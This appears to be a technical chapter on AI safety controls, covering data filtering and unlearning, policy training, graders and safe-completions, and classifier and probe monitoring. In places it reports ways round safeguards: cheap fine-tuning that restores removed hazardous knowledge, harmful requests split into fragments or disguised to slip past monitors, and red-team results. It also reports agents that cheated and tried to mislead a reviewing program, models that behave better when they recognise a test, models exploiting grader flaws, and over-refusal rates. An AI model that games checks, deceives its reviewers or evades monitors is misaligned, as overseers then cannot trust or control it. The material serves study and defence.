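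Removing data may be the wrong control for bias. If a hiring data set contains few women, deleting records could make it less representative, whereas the reweighting described in the previous section keeps every record. Filtering out offensive text does not reliably produce a well-behaved model either. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for harmful content, and found that these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than models trained on unfiltered data. Their tentative explanation is that a scientific fact appears in a small number of documents, while a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive.

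### Unlearning, and how easily models relearn

Filtering comes too late if someone asks a developer to erase their personal data after it has trained the model, or if tests reveal hazardous knowledge that the filter missed. The developer can retrain the model without the data, at great cost, or try unlearning.

One widely used method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It works on activations, the numbers that a model calculates internally as it processes text. The developer needs a "forget" set of texts on the unwanted subject and a "retain" set of other texts. RMU then adjusts the weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

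loss = ‖h_new(forget) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h_new(retain) − h_old(retain)‖²

Here h_old and h_new are the activations before and after unlearning, u is a fixed random direction, and c scales it. The first term pushes the activations for forget texts towards a meaningless random pattern. The second term keeps the activations for retain texts close to their original values, and α sets its weight.

Unlearning makes a model answer badly on the unwanted subject, but bad answers are weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment on a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method. Fine-tuning the model on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous capabilities. The researchers who ran the experiment concluded that unlearning, like refusal training, mostly hides knowledge.

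A business could undo such a control by accident. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia text with no hazardous content. The fine-tuning quickly defeated circuit breaking, a related technique that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, but the filtered models did not regain the missing knowledge. A company that fine-tunes a purchased model on its own documents should therefore repeat any test that the developer passed by using unlearning.

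Filtered models generally take longer to relearn the removed material, but the size of the advantage varies. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of hazardous-topic text, more than ten times what models with post-training safeguards withstood. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to remove biology from a much smaller model trained on Wikipedia. The model relearned the subject after 13 million tokens when they had used RMU, and after 85 million when they had filtered out the biology articles. Rathi and Radford found that undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, while undoing the replacement of individual tokens took 13 times as many. These studies used different subjects and measures, so none of the ratios reliably predicts the result for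 another model.

The effects of newer unlearning methods may last longer. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes relearning to methods that train a model to suppress knowledge instead of erasing it, and proposes restricting which weights can change. The improvement it reports comes from its authors' own tests.

Checking whether an erasure worked is hard because researchers usually don't know which parameters store a given fact. *LACUNA* (2026) plants personal profiles in chosen parameters of a model, so researchers can test whether an unlearning method changes the right ones. The test could help a provider choose a method, but it would not prove that the method had erased a real person's data from a commercial model.

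### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filtering depends on labels, and labelling billions of documents always leaves errors. If a training set contains a million hazardous documents, a filter that catches 98% of them still lets 20,000 through.

Shilov and colleagues developed a method that tolerates some of these errors. They reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. When the model trains on a document labelled as biology, only the reserved weights change. When it trains on text labelled as safe, they switch the reserved part off, so the model learns to work without it. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

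Unlabelled biology documents can change any of the weights, but in tests they mostly changed the reserved ones, because those already handled the subject. In a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge, failing to identify some of the Spanish text weakened this method less than it weakened filtering. In a model trained on Wikipedia, relearning the unwanted knowledge took 92 million tokens, about as many as after strict filtering, but the method made training on general knowledge about 6% less efficient.

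*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every layer of the network. In the main experiment, a model with 800 million parameters had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Removing a module reduced the model's ability in that subject about as much as filtering the data would have. The pattern held for models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

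A provider could use GRAM to switch on the virology module for vetted researchers and leave it off for everyone else. Training the modules is a training-stage control, but switching one off for a particular user is an inference-stage control because the stored weights do not change. Anyone publishing the weights would have to delete the module first.

Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, calls the results preliminary and has not used GRAM in any of its production models. Roland and colleagues tested relearning with only about half a million tokens, and they expect an attacker with more data or computing power to recover some of the knowledge.

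*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also starts from filtered data but adds training steps that make the model worse at predicting medical text. At one billion parameters, relearning then took more than 20 times as many medical tokens as after filtering alone. But stronger suppression can also make the model worse at predicting text that the developer wants to keep.

### Whether a model can be misused for what it never learned

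The main argument for filtering is that nobody can extract knowledge that a model does not have, whereas a jailbreak can defeat a refusal because the answer is still in the weights. This holds if the harmful task depends on particular facts, the filter has removed the material that teaches them, and nobody supplies them later, but any of these conditions can fail.

Dual-use knowledge, which has both beneficial and harmful uses, is hard to remove selectively. Understanding how a virus infects cells helps people design vaccines as well as weapons. Shilov and colleagues report that the biology filter built by O'Brien and colleagues had 44% precision at 98% recall, so more than half of the documents it flagged were outside the target category. Chen and colleagues found that overly aggressive filtering mainly harmed ordinary chemistry and biology. Cybersecurity may be harder still, since defenders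 need to understand the attacks they are trying to stop. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this overlap between offensive and defensive skills as an unsolved problem for filtering.

Users can also supply the missing information through a search tool or an uploaded document, and a model that lacks the facts may still be able to read, combine and explain them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well on this open-book test. Circuit breaking impaired the models' ability to use the abstracts, which is a good reason to combine it with filtering. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models on hazardous text before giving them the abstracts, every defence failed.

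O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can find the information with a search tool, a person could use the same tool, so the model may add little. This is convincing for a fact stated plainly on one page, but less so when the information is scattered across fifty technical papers that a novice could not understand without the model's help.

Finally, a model may work out removed knowledge from harmless data. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, an online essay, argues that a sufficiently capable model will learn dangerous information if that information helps it predict the "safe" text. In a simple early example, GPT-2 was trained on English documents but picked up basic French from phrases quoted in them.

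An experiment on proteins offers some more direct evidence. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models on protein sequences instead of text and left out viral proteins. Their largest model, with 3 billion parameters, was clearly worse than an unfiltered model at predicting the effects of mutations in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but almost as good for the influenza family. The filtered model may have applied what it learned from other proteins, or the unfiltered model may have been so weak on influenza that filtering could not make performance much worse.

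In experiments that compared models of several sizes, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models generally grew with size, which is encouraging. But the largest model in those comparisons had 5 billion parameters, and Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if much more capable models learn from the few hazardous examples that filtering misses. None of the experiments tested whether a person could do more harm with the unfiltered model.

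### Why published weights change the problem

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the filters on the developer's servers no longer apply, and users can fine-tune the model to stop refusing requests. The main control left is what the model did or did not learn during training.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accordingly treats the choice of training data as a leading safeguard for open-weight models, but advises developers not to rely on it alone. Experts had rated it lower before most of these experiments. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 measures, and neither data curation nor unlearning was among the eight priority measures. Input and output filtering was among them, but a developer cannot enforce it on a model that other people run.

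The protection that filtering gives an open-weight model depends on how much it costs an attacker to reverse it. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a fine-tuning run like O'Brien and colleagues' longest would cost about $50 in computing time, and they assume such a run would restore the lost knowledge. They restored their own largest protein model's lost performance on viruses for $47 to $79.

However, computing time may not be the main expense. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be harder to obtain, because the WMDP data sets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make and genuinely dangerous material would require rarer expertise. Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that their $50 estimate assumes the attacker already has suitable data. This is realistic for viral proteins, because public databases contain the sequences. Filtering is therefore likely to protect best where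 the removed knowledge is hard to collect again, and an assessor should estimate the cost of collecting it for each subject separately.

Outsiders can rarely check what a developer filtered. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI said it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of its open-weight model, gpt-oss. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites a finding that one implementation of filtering was ineffective on that model. O'Brien and colleagues note that the developers who mention such filtering have not said precisely what they removed or how they measured its success.

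Before publishing weights, a developer can attack its own model by fine-tuning it on the removed subject, giving it relevant documents, and then doing both together. It should record how much data and computing time each attack needed. If the model regains the knowledge with too little of either, the developer can still filter again, retrain or keep the weights private, but after publication it can correct only the next version.

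## Training a model to follow a written policy

To enforce many rules, a developer writes a policy describing how the model should behave and trains the model to follow it. Filtering the training data can't enforce these rules because they concern how the model uses knowledge, such as cybersecurity, that it needs for legitimate work.

This training usually has two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning on example answers that follow the policy. The second is reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually another model, rewards answers according to how well they follow the policy.

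### The policy document

OpenAI calls its policy document the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a target for training and testing, usually up to three months ahead of the models' current behavior. The Spec contains hard rules, which neither users nor businesses building on the model can override, and defaults, which they can. Refusing to help build a bomb is a hard rule. A rule against abuse ranks lower, so the model will normally make fun of a user who asks it to.

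When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher rank. OpenAI settles some other conflicts in the text. For example, the assistant should be warm and honest, but it should not tell white lies. For unclear cases, the document lists points to weigh and gives pairs of acceptable and unacceptable answers. In one pair, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the assistant should start on the plan without first asking the user to justify the business ethically.

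If a developer writes a legal duty into the policy as a default, a user's instruction could override it. A duty that users cannot waive should be a hard rule, ideally with a control outside the model as well.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new policy document for its Claude models, called a constitution. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the company uses it to create training data and rank answers. The document relies more on principles than on rigid rules but keeps some absolute limits, including a ban on helping with biological weapons. Anthropic explains its reasons at length because it thinks this makes training more likely to produce good values. It warns that Claude's answers may not always match the document.

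A principle can guide a model in situations nobody foresaw, but two graders may apply it differently. A precise rule is easier to test, so it suits legal duties with a clear boundary, such as telling customers they are talking to a machine.

### From the policy to example answers

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI made example answers for GPT-5. Each safety-related prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and each category has its own policy text.

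1. Software adds the policy text to the prompt, with an instruction to consult it.
2. A model writes out its reasoning about the policy and then an answer.
3. A second model, which also has the policy text, checks the answer. The developer discards unsafe ones.
4. The developer trains the model on the original prompt, the reasoning and the answer, leaving out the policy text.

Because the policy text is missing in the last step, the model has to learn to recall and apply the policy by itself.

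### The training objective

In reinforcement learning, the developer usually tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

J(θ) = E[R(x, y)] − β · D(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for a prompt and y for the model's answer. R is the grader's score, called the reward, and E means the average over many prompts and answers. The model in training is π_θ, and π_ref is the starting model, usually the product of supervised fine-tuning. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. The developer chooses β, which sets how heavily training penalises this divergence.

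Without the penalty, the model might lose other abilities or learn odd answers that happen to please the grader. But too large a penalty can stop it from learning the policy, as an invented example shows. Suppose the starting model declines a certain prohibited request 10% of the time, and the grader gives 1 for declining and 0 for complying. The objective is highest when the trained model declines with this probability:

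p = 0.1·e^(1/β) ÷ (0.1·e^(1/β) + 0.9)

With β = 0.2, the model would decline 94% of the time. With β = 1, it would decline only 23% of the time and break the policy in most cases. If the example answers had already raised the starting rate to 60%, the model would decline 80% of the time even with β = 1, so good example answers reduce how much reinforcement learning has to change the model's behavior.

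### Preferences, principles and policy text

Developers have expressed their policies to models in three main ways.

| Method | What the developer supplies | How it affects the model |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People's choices between answers | A reward model learns to predict the choices and scores new answers |
| Constitutional AI (Anthropic, 2022) | Written principles | A model uses the principles to criticise and compare answers |
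| Deliberative alignment (OpenAI, 2024) | The full policy text | The model learns to reason about the text before answering |

A model trained only on human feedback never receives the policy. It learns from the choices of people who may have read the policy, and it also learns any habits reflected in those choices, such as preferring confident answers. If the developer changes a rule, it may have to collect new choices. Constitutional AI reduced human labelling by having a model compare many of the responses. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for its o1 and o3 models, lets the developer edit the policy text and generate new examples from it.

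With all three methods, the policy affects the model only through training. If a developer publishes a new version of the policy, models already in use will not follow the changes until the developer retrains those models or adds the new text to their instructions.

### Refusal, partial help and full help

OpenAI trained its earlier models to comply or refuse depending on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan and colleagues show the weakness of this approach with a question that either a fireworks technician or someone building a bomb might ask, about the electrical set-up for igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The o3 model gave full calculations when the question was worded like an engineering problem, but refused a blunter version that asked for the same information.

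For GPT-5, OpenAI changed both the written rule and the training reward. The new rule prohibits answers that would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. It allows general information but not detailed, usable instructions. If the user clearly states an intention to cause harm, the model should refuse to give even general information.

The grader gives each answer a safety score, s, and a helpfulness score, h, both between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as safer alternatives. The reward is the product:

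r = h × s

With invented scores, the fireworks question might work out like this:

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Partial help: safety standards and what to ask the manufacturer, but no electrical values | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Full help: the complete calculation | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |

Training on these scores would favour partial help, which OpenAI calls a safe-completion. GPT-5's actual answer was similar. The model declined to give the values, pointed to fire-safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered a circuit template without numbers.

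The result depends heavily on the grader. If a lenient grader gave the full calculation a safety score of 0.7, the calculation would earn a reward of 0.70 and training would favour giving full help. The rule also disadvantages licensed technicians, because the model withholds the values from everyone.

Yuan and colleagues compared two otherwise similar models, one trained with refusals and one with safe-completions, on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on prompts with unclear intent and about as safe on the rest, although it did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illicit activity. A smaller share of its unsafe answers were seriously harmful.

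It also scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on malicious prompts, on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of this gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal a 1 and a refusal with safety advice at least a 2. Human reviewers, who had not seen OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of its answers safe, against 87% for the refusal model. They found it more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

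GPT-5 outperformed o3 by wider margins, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to safe-completion training alone. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. These percentages do not show how often each model gave an unsafe answer.

### Excessive refusal

A model that refuses everything would pass any test of only harmful requests. Developers also need harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a student's question about how vaccines weaken a virus. Under the reward above, a full and safe answer to that question could earn 1.0 and a bare refusal 0.1, so training would discourage the refusal.

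Even a low rate of mistaken refusals can affect many people. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the model wrongly refuses 1% of the harmless ones, it will refuse about ten harmless requests for every harmful one it receives. A company can lower its reported refusal rate by giving vague partial answers instead of refusing, so it should also check whether users got the help they were entitled to.

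Other researchers have also moved away from plain refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering a model's answers at inference, cites findings that refusal training can be shallow and easy to bypass. It also describes a growing body of work on safe answers that explain the problem and offer alternatives.

### Training a model on the law

In *Safety Compliance*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2025) used the law as the policy. They trained a model to decide whether a described situation complies with the AI Act or the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law.

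They first arranged each law as a tree, with chapters branching into articles and then clauses, so each path down the tree gave one rule with its context. For every rule, they had DeepSeek-V3.1, a large language model, write one permitted case and one prohibited case. Each case included the parties, the facts, the arguments on both sides and the jurisdiction, and the facts were not supposed to reveal the verdict. In one case, German police use live facial recognition at a Berlin railway station to find a suspected human trafficker, with judicial approval for 48 hours. The facts closely follow an exception to the AI Act's ban on such systems.

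This produced 1,684 cases for the AI Act and 1,012 for the GDPR. The researchers used half of them for training and half for testing.

To make the example answers, the researchers gave DeepSeek-V3.1 the regulations, a case and the correct verdict, and asked it to explain why the verdict was right. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on these explanations. This trained Qwen3-8B to imitate reasoning that started from a known verdict.

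In the reinforcement learning stage, the model made five attempts at each case and received this reward for each:

reward = format × (correct + 1/9)

"Format" is 1 if the answer has the required layout and 0 if not, and "correct" is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if not. An answer in the required layout earns 10/9 if it is correct and 1/9 if it is wrong, and any other answer earns nothing. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each attempt's reward with the average of all five. If three attempts are correct and two are wrong, the correct ones become more likely.

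The reward does not measure the quality of the reasoning. A model could cite the wrong article, guess the verdict and still receive the full reward. With only two possible verdicts, a random guess is right half the time.

| Model | Accuracy on AI Act cases | Accuracy on GDPR cases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before this training | 56.41% | 65.42% |
| After the example answers | 63.66% | 75.69% |
| After reinforcement learning | 66.86% | 77.27% |
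| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 59.03% | 64.03% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier | 48.34% | 48.22% |

The training helped the model predict the labels, and most of the improvement came from the example answers. The trained model still got about a third of the AI Act cases wrong.

### Whether synthetic cases show legal compliance

The labels are uncertain. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the cases, but when it judged them without being given the verdicts, its answers matched only 59% of the AI Act labels. Some cases may lack the facts needed for a verdict, and some labels may be wrong. Three PhD students rated 50 cases for each law, and the average scores for legal alignment, coherence and relevance were all above 95%, but these ratings did not include an independent verdict on each case.

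The test also covers the AI Act unevenly. The published percentages imply that 320 of the 842 test cases came from Chapter 1, on scope and definitions, and 125 from Chapter 2, on banned practices. The final model judged 68 of those 125 correctly, or 54.4%, which is hardly better than guessing. A provider relying on the overall average could miss this weakness on banned practices.

Hu and colleagues also report results for a second starting model, Qwen2.5-7B. Its final scores exactly match the first model's in every chapter of both laws, which is very unlikely for two separately trained models. One set may have been copied by mistake, so the second result only weakly confirms the first.

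Even perfect scores would only show that the model can judge conduct described to it. A model might correctly label a practice as unlawful and still carry it out when a user asks. To test compliance, an assessor would have to put the model in that situation and record what it does.

The law also changes. The researchers created their cases in 2025, before the AI Omnibus added the ban on intimate imagery, so a model trained on those cases would need new ones to learn the ban.

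A model like this could still be useful for a first check or as one of several graders in training. Before relying on it, a company would need to test it on cases judged by independent lawyers, preferably based on real disputes and kept out of the training data.

### How closely released models follow their policies

In 2026 OpenAI published a set of tests that covers as much of the Model Spec as possible, with a few examples for each part. OpenAI reports compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 80% for o3, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company says a small part of the improvement comes from testing older models against newer policies. The tests do not reflect how often users make each kind of request, so the scores do not measure how often the models break the policy in ordinary conversations.

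Outside researchers have run similar tests. *SpecEval* (2025) turned developers' published policies into test prompts and audited 16 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed 84% of Anthropic's policy on average, and GPT-4.1 followed 79% of OpenAI's. The policies differ, so the scores cannot be used to rank the two models. GPT-4.1 scored lower on regulated advice than it did overall, and the regulated advice score would matter more to a bank.

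OpenAI gives several reasons why its models depart from the Model Spec. Training may lag behind a new edition, teach the wrong behaviour by accident, or fail to cover unusual situations. A model can also learn to give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI revised the document again on 18 August 2026. The changes include how the model should treat teenagers and respond to false premises. An assessor therefore needs to know which edition a developer used for training and which for testing.

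Both sets of tests measure behaviour. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* distinguishes behavioural evidence from evidence about the developer's process and finds significant gaps in both. To learn how a developer trained its model to follow a rule, a regulator would need process evidence, such as the training examples and the grader's instructions.

### Graders that reward the appearance of compliance

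Developers often use language models as graders because people cannot read millions of answers. OpenAI compared people's preferences with a grader's rankings based on the Model Spec, and the two agreed about 80% of the time. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. Some disagreements may reflect people's objections to the policy, so the comparison does not measure the grader's error rate.

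If a grader makes a consistent mistake, reinforcement learning will train the model to exploit it. Suppose a grader gives high marks to any answer that opens with "I am not a financial adviser". The model may learn to add that sentence and then recommend specific shares, which could still break the rule against unauthorised advice. If the developer uses the same grader to test the finished model, the test won't detect the problem.

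The developer can use a different grader for testing and have experts review a random sample of answers, including some that the grader passed. For a legal rule, the experts should judge whether the whole answer is lawful before they see the grader's score.

### Training away known failures

In August 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an experiment on whether AI agents could find training methods that correct known kinds of bad behaviour. The experiment covered ten kinds, including deception, privacy violations, bias and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). An earlier agent, described in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), had reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks through fine-tuning.

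For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method and trained a small model for about 30 minutes, then used the results to plan its next attempt. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions. The researchers rejected any method that significantly worsened the model's general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following.

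They measured progress on each test with this formula:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

Raising a model's score from 0.40 to 0.85 closes 75% of the gap to a perfect score. For each failure, the researchers took the geometric mean of progress on three to five tests, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero for that failure.

According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a test that the agents had not worked on. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, when the agents worked on only one test, the improvement did not generalise, which is a risk for any company that trains its model against a single compliance test.

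The agents also beat proposals from 28 human safety researchers on the seven failures those proposals addressed. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their proposals after seeing results, while each agent score was the best of about 150 attempts.

In a harder trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on a simulated audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. The best method used only about 2,400 examples. Sonnet 5 had used results from the same kind of audit to improve its attempts, so the 65% may overstate how well the model would behave elsewhere.

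The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In the others, agents imitated the format of the tests in their training data or tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. None of these attempts became a reported result.

The experiment is good evidence that developers can reduce failures they already have several sound tests for. It provides much less evidence about rare failures, unknown failures or duties that are hard to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research on such problems could contain errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving a developer wrongly confident that its model is safe.

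### Suspected tests and later training

A model may follow its policy more closely when a prompt looks like a test. Tests can have recognisable features, such as an invented company or an unusually convenient chance to cheat. If most training prompts share these features, the model may learn to behave well mainly when they are present. In their work on larger models, Chen, Wen and Kirchner rejected methods that made a model more likely to recognise a test. Rejecting such methods helps keep training from making the problem worse, but it does not measure how much of the model's good behaviour already depends on recognising tests.

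An assessor could write each request in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one that resembles ordinary use, and compare how often the model breaks a rule. If it does so in 1% of the obvious tests and 4% of the realistic ones, the assessor should use the higher figure and investigate the difference. The model may have recognised the test, or some other change in the wording may have affected its response. Real prompts are also a useful check. Yuan and colleagues used anonymised ones from ChatGPT, but a provider needs a lawful basis for using its customers' conversations.

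Later training can also weaken the behaviour. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did not test whether their improvements persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, such as coding, where the reward may depend only on finishing the job. A developer that trains for policy compliance first and coding afterwards should repeat its policy tests on the final version.

The same applies when a customer fine-tunes a model. If a bank trains its chatbot on transcripts from its sales staff, the chatbot may learn to recommend investments, even though the original model declined to. The bank's repeat tests should include harmless requests, because the new training could also make the chatbot too cautious.

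## Filtering and monitoring inputs and outputs

Even a well-trained model sometimes breaks its policy, so providers also run separate software that checks requests and answers during use. Some of these controls block an answer before the user receives it, while others only flag the conversation for staff to review later.

### One request through a deployed system

If the bank's chatbot from the earlier example has every common control, a customer's question passes through seven steps.

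| Step | Information available | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | None, because it is fixed text written in advance | Nothing directly, but it makes some answers less likely |
| Input classifier | The request, and sometimes earlier messages | A request, before the model answers it |
| Model | The system prompt, the conversation and any retrieved documents | Its own answer, by refusing or giving partial help |
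| Output classifier | The answer as the model produces it, and sometimes the request | The rest of an answer, although the user may already have read the beginning |
| Logging | Whatever the provider chooses to record | Nothing |
| Later review | Whole conversations, and others from the same account | Nothing that the user has already received |
| Account action | The reviewer's findings | Future requests from that account |

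The bank might use the system prompt to tell the model to discuss only the bank's products and never to recommend an investment. This is the easiest control to write, and the bank can change it in minutes, but nothing outside the model enforces it. The model processes the prompt and the customer's message together, so a persistent customer may get an answer that the prompt forbids. The bank should therefore measure how often the model departs from the prompt, and repeat the test whenever someone edits it. Ordinary software is often a more reliable way to meet a legal duty. For example, it can display a fixed notice in the chat window that the customer is talking to a machine, whatever the model writes.

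When a classifier flags a request, the system can refuse it or send it to a less capable model. According to Leodex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash*, Claude Fable 5 passed flagged biology and cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and notified the user. It gave worse answers to people suspected of building competing models, without notifying them. After complaints, Anthropic promised to make this control visible too, even though this would produce more false positives. Hidden controls make a model harder to assess, because a tester can't tell whether a poor answer reflects the model's ability or a control.

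Later review can find misuse that no single message reveals, such as a harmful task that a user has split into harmless-looking steps. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tests some monitors on only one of the assistant's messages and others on the conversation so far. It instructs monitors to judge what the assistant did rather than how malicious the request was. Otherwise, a monitor could give the same score to a harmful request that the assistant refused and one that it carried out.

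If the reviewers find a violation, the provider can act against the account. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) lists warnings, slower or limited access, suspension and termination. Both the review and these actions depend on the logs, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that one internal setting had switched off both the blocking and the logging.

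### Separate text classifiers

The most common detector is a second model that scores the text. The provider sets a threshold, and the system flags anything that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text.

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic described an influential version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They wrote a list of harmful and permitted kinds of content, which they called a constitution (a different document from the one that sets out Claude's behaviour). They used it to generate artificial examples, on which they trained one classifier to check inputs and another to check outputs as the model produced them. The system increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

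Anthropic's researchers later found that the input classifier missed some harmful requests that were split into fragments, and that the output classifier missed some harmful answers that looked harmless without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced both with an exchange classifier, which evaluates each part of the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

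This made detection use more compute, so they added a lighter first stage. A small classifier checked all the traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one. Because the small classifier could not refuse requests by itself, it was acceptable for it to flag many harmless ones. In the final system, a probe, described below, replaced the small classifier and passed on about 5.5% of traffic.

The researchers tested each design by paying people to look for a way to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many of the grading criteria as an answer from an unprotected model. A method that worked on more than five questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

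| Design | Computing cost, relative to the older design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

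If the older design still added 23% to the computing power needed to run the model, the final design would add less than 1%.

The refusal rate improved less than the headline comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design already refused only 0.073%. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the final system scored real traffic without blocking it. This figure includes any requests that deserved a refusal, so the rate of wrong refusals can't be higher than 0.05%.

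The table is weaker evidence that the final design is the hardest to defeat. If that design were no more robust than the two-classifier cascade, testers making 198,000 attempts would still have found one vulnerability or none about half the time. The designs also protected different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and payments partway through. No tester found a method that worked on all eight questions against the final design, though experts outside the paid programme found such methods against the cascade, with considerable effort.

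### Probes that read the model's activity

A probe is a small classifier that works on a model's internal activations instead of on text. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates this score for each token:

score = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, and w and b are numbers that the probe learns from labelled examples. The function σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The model calculates the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model, compared with 8 billion for running even a small separate model.

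One misleading token can produce a high score by chance. To prevent false alarms, during training the researchers averaged the values inside the brackets over 16 tokens before applying σ. For example, if one token has a value of 8, which alone would give a score above 0.99, and the other fifteen each have −2, the average is about −1.4. This gives a score of 0.20, and the probe raises no alarm.

Averaging causes the opposite problem when the text is very long. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some test prompts contained one harmful request among hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of these. The probe they selected averaged over 10 tokens at a time and took the highest average, and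 it missed 3%. Another design, which relied on the highest-scoring individual tokens, was too sensitive to isolated signals and flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

The researchers compared their probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which they gave written instructions for judging each prompt.

| Test prompts | Simple averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests, wrongly flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
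| Harmless security questions, wrongly flagged | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Short harmful requests, missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Harmful requests in very long prompts, missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Harmful requests built up over several messages, missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Harmful requests that another model had disguised, missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |
| Overall weighted error | 6.18% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

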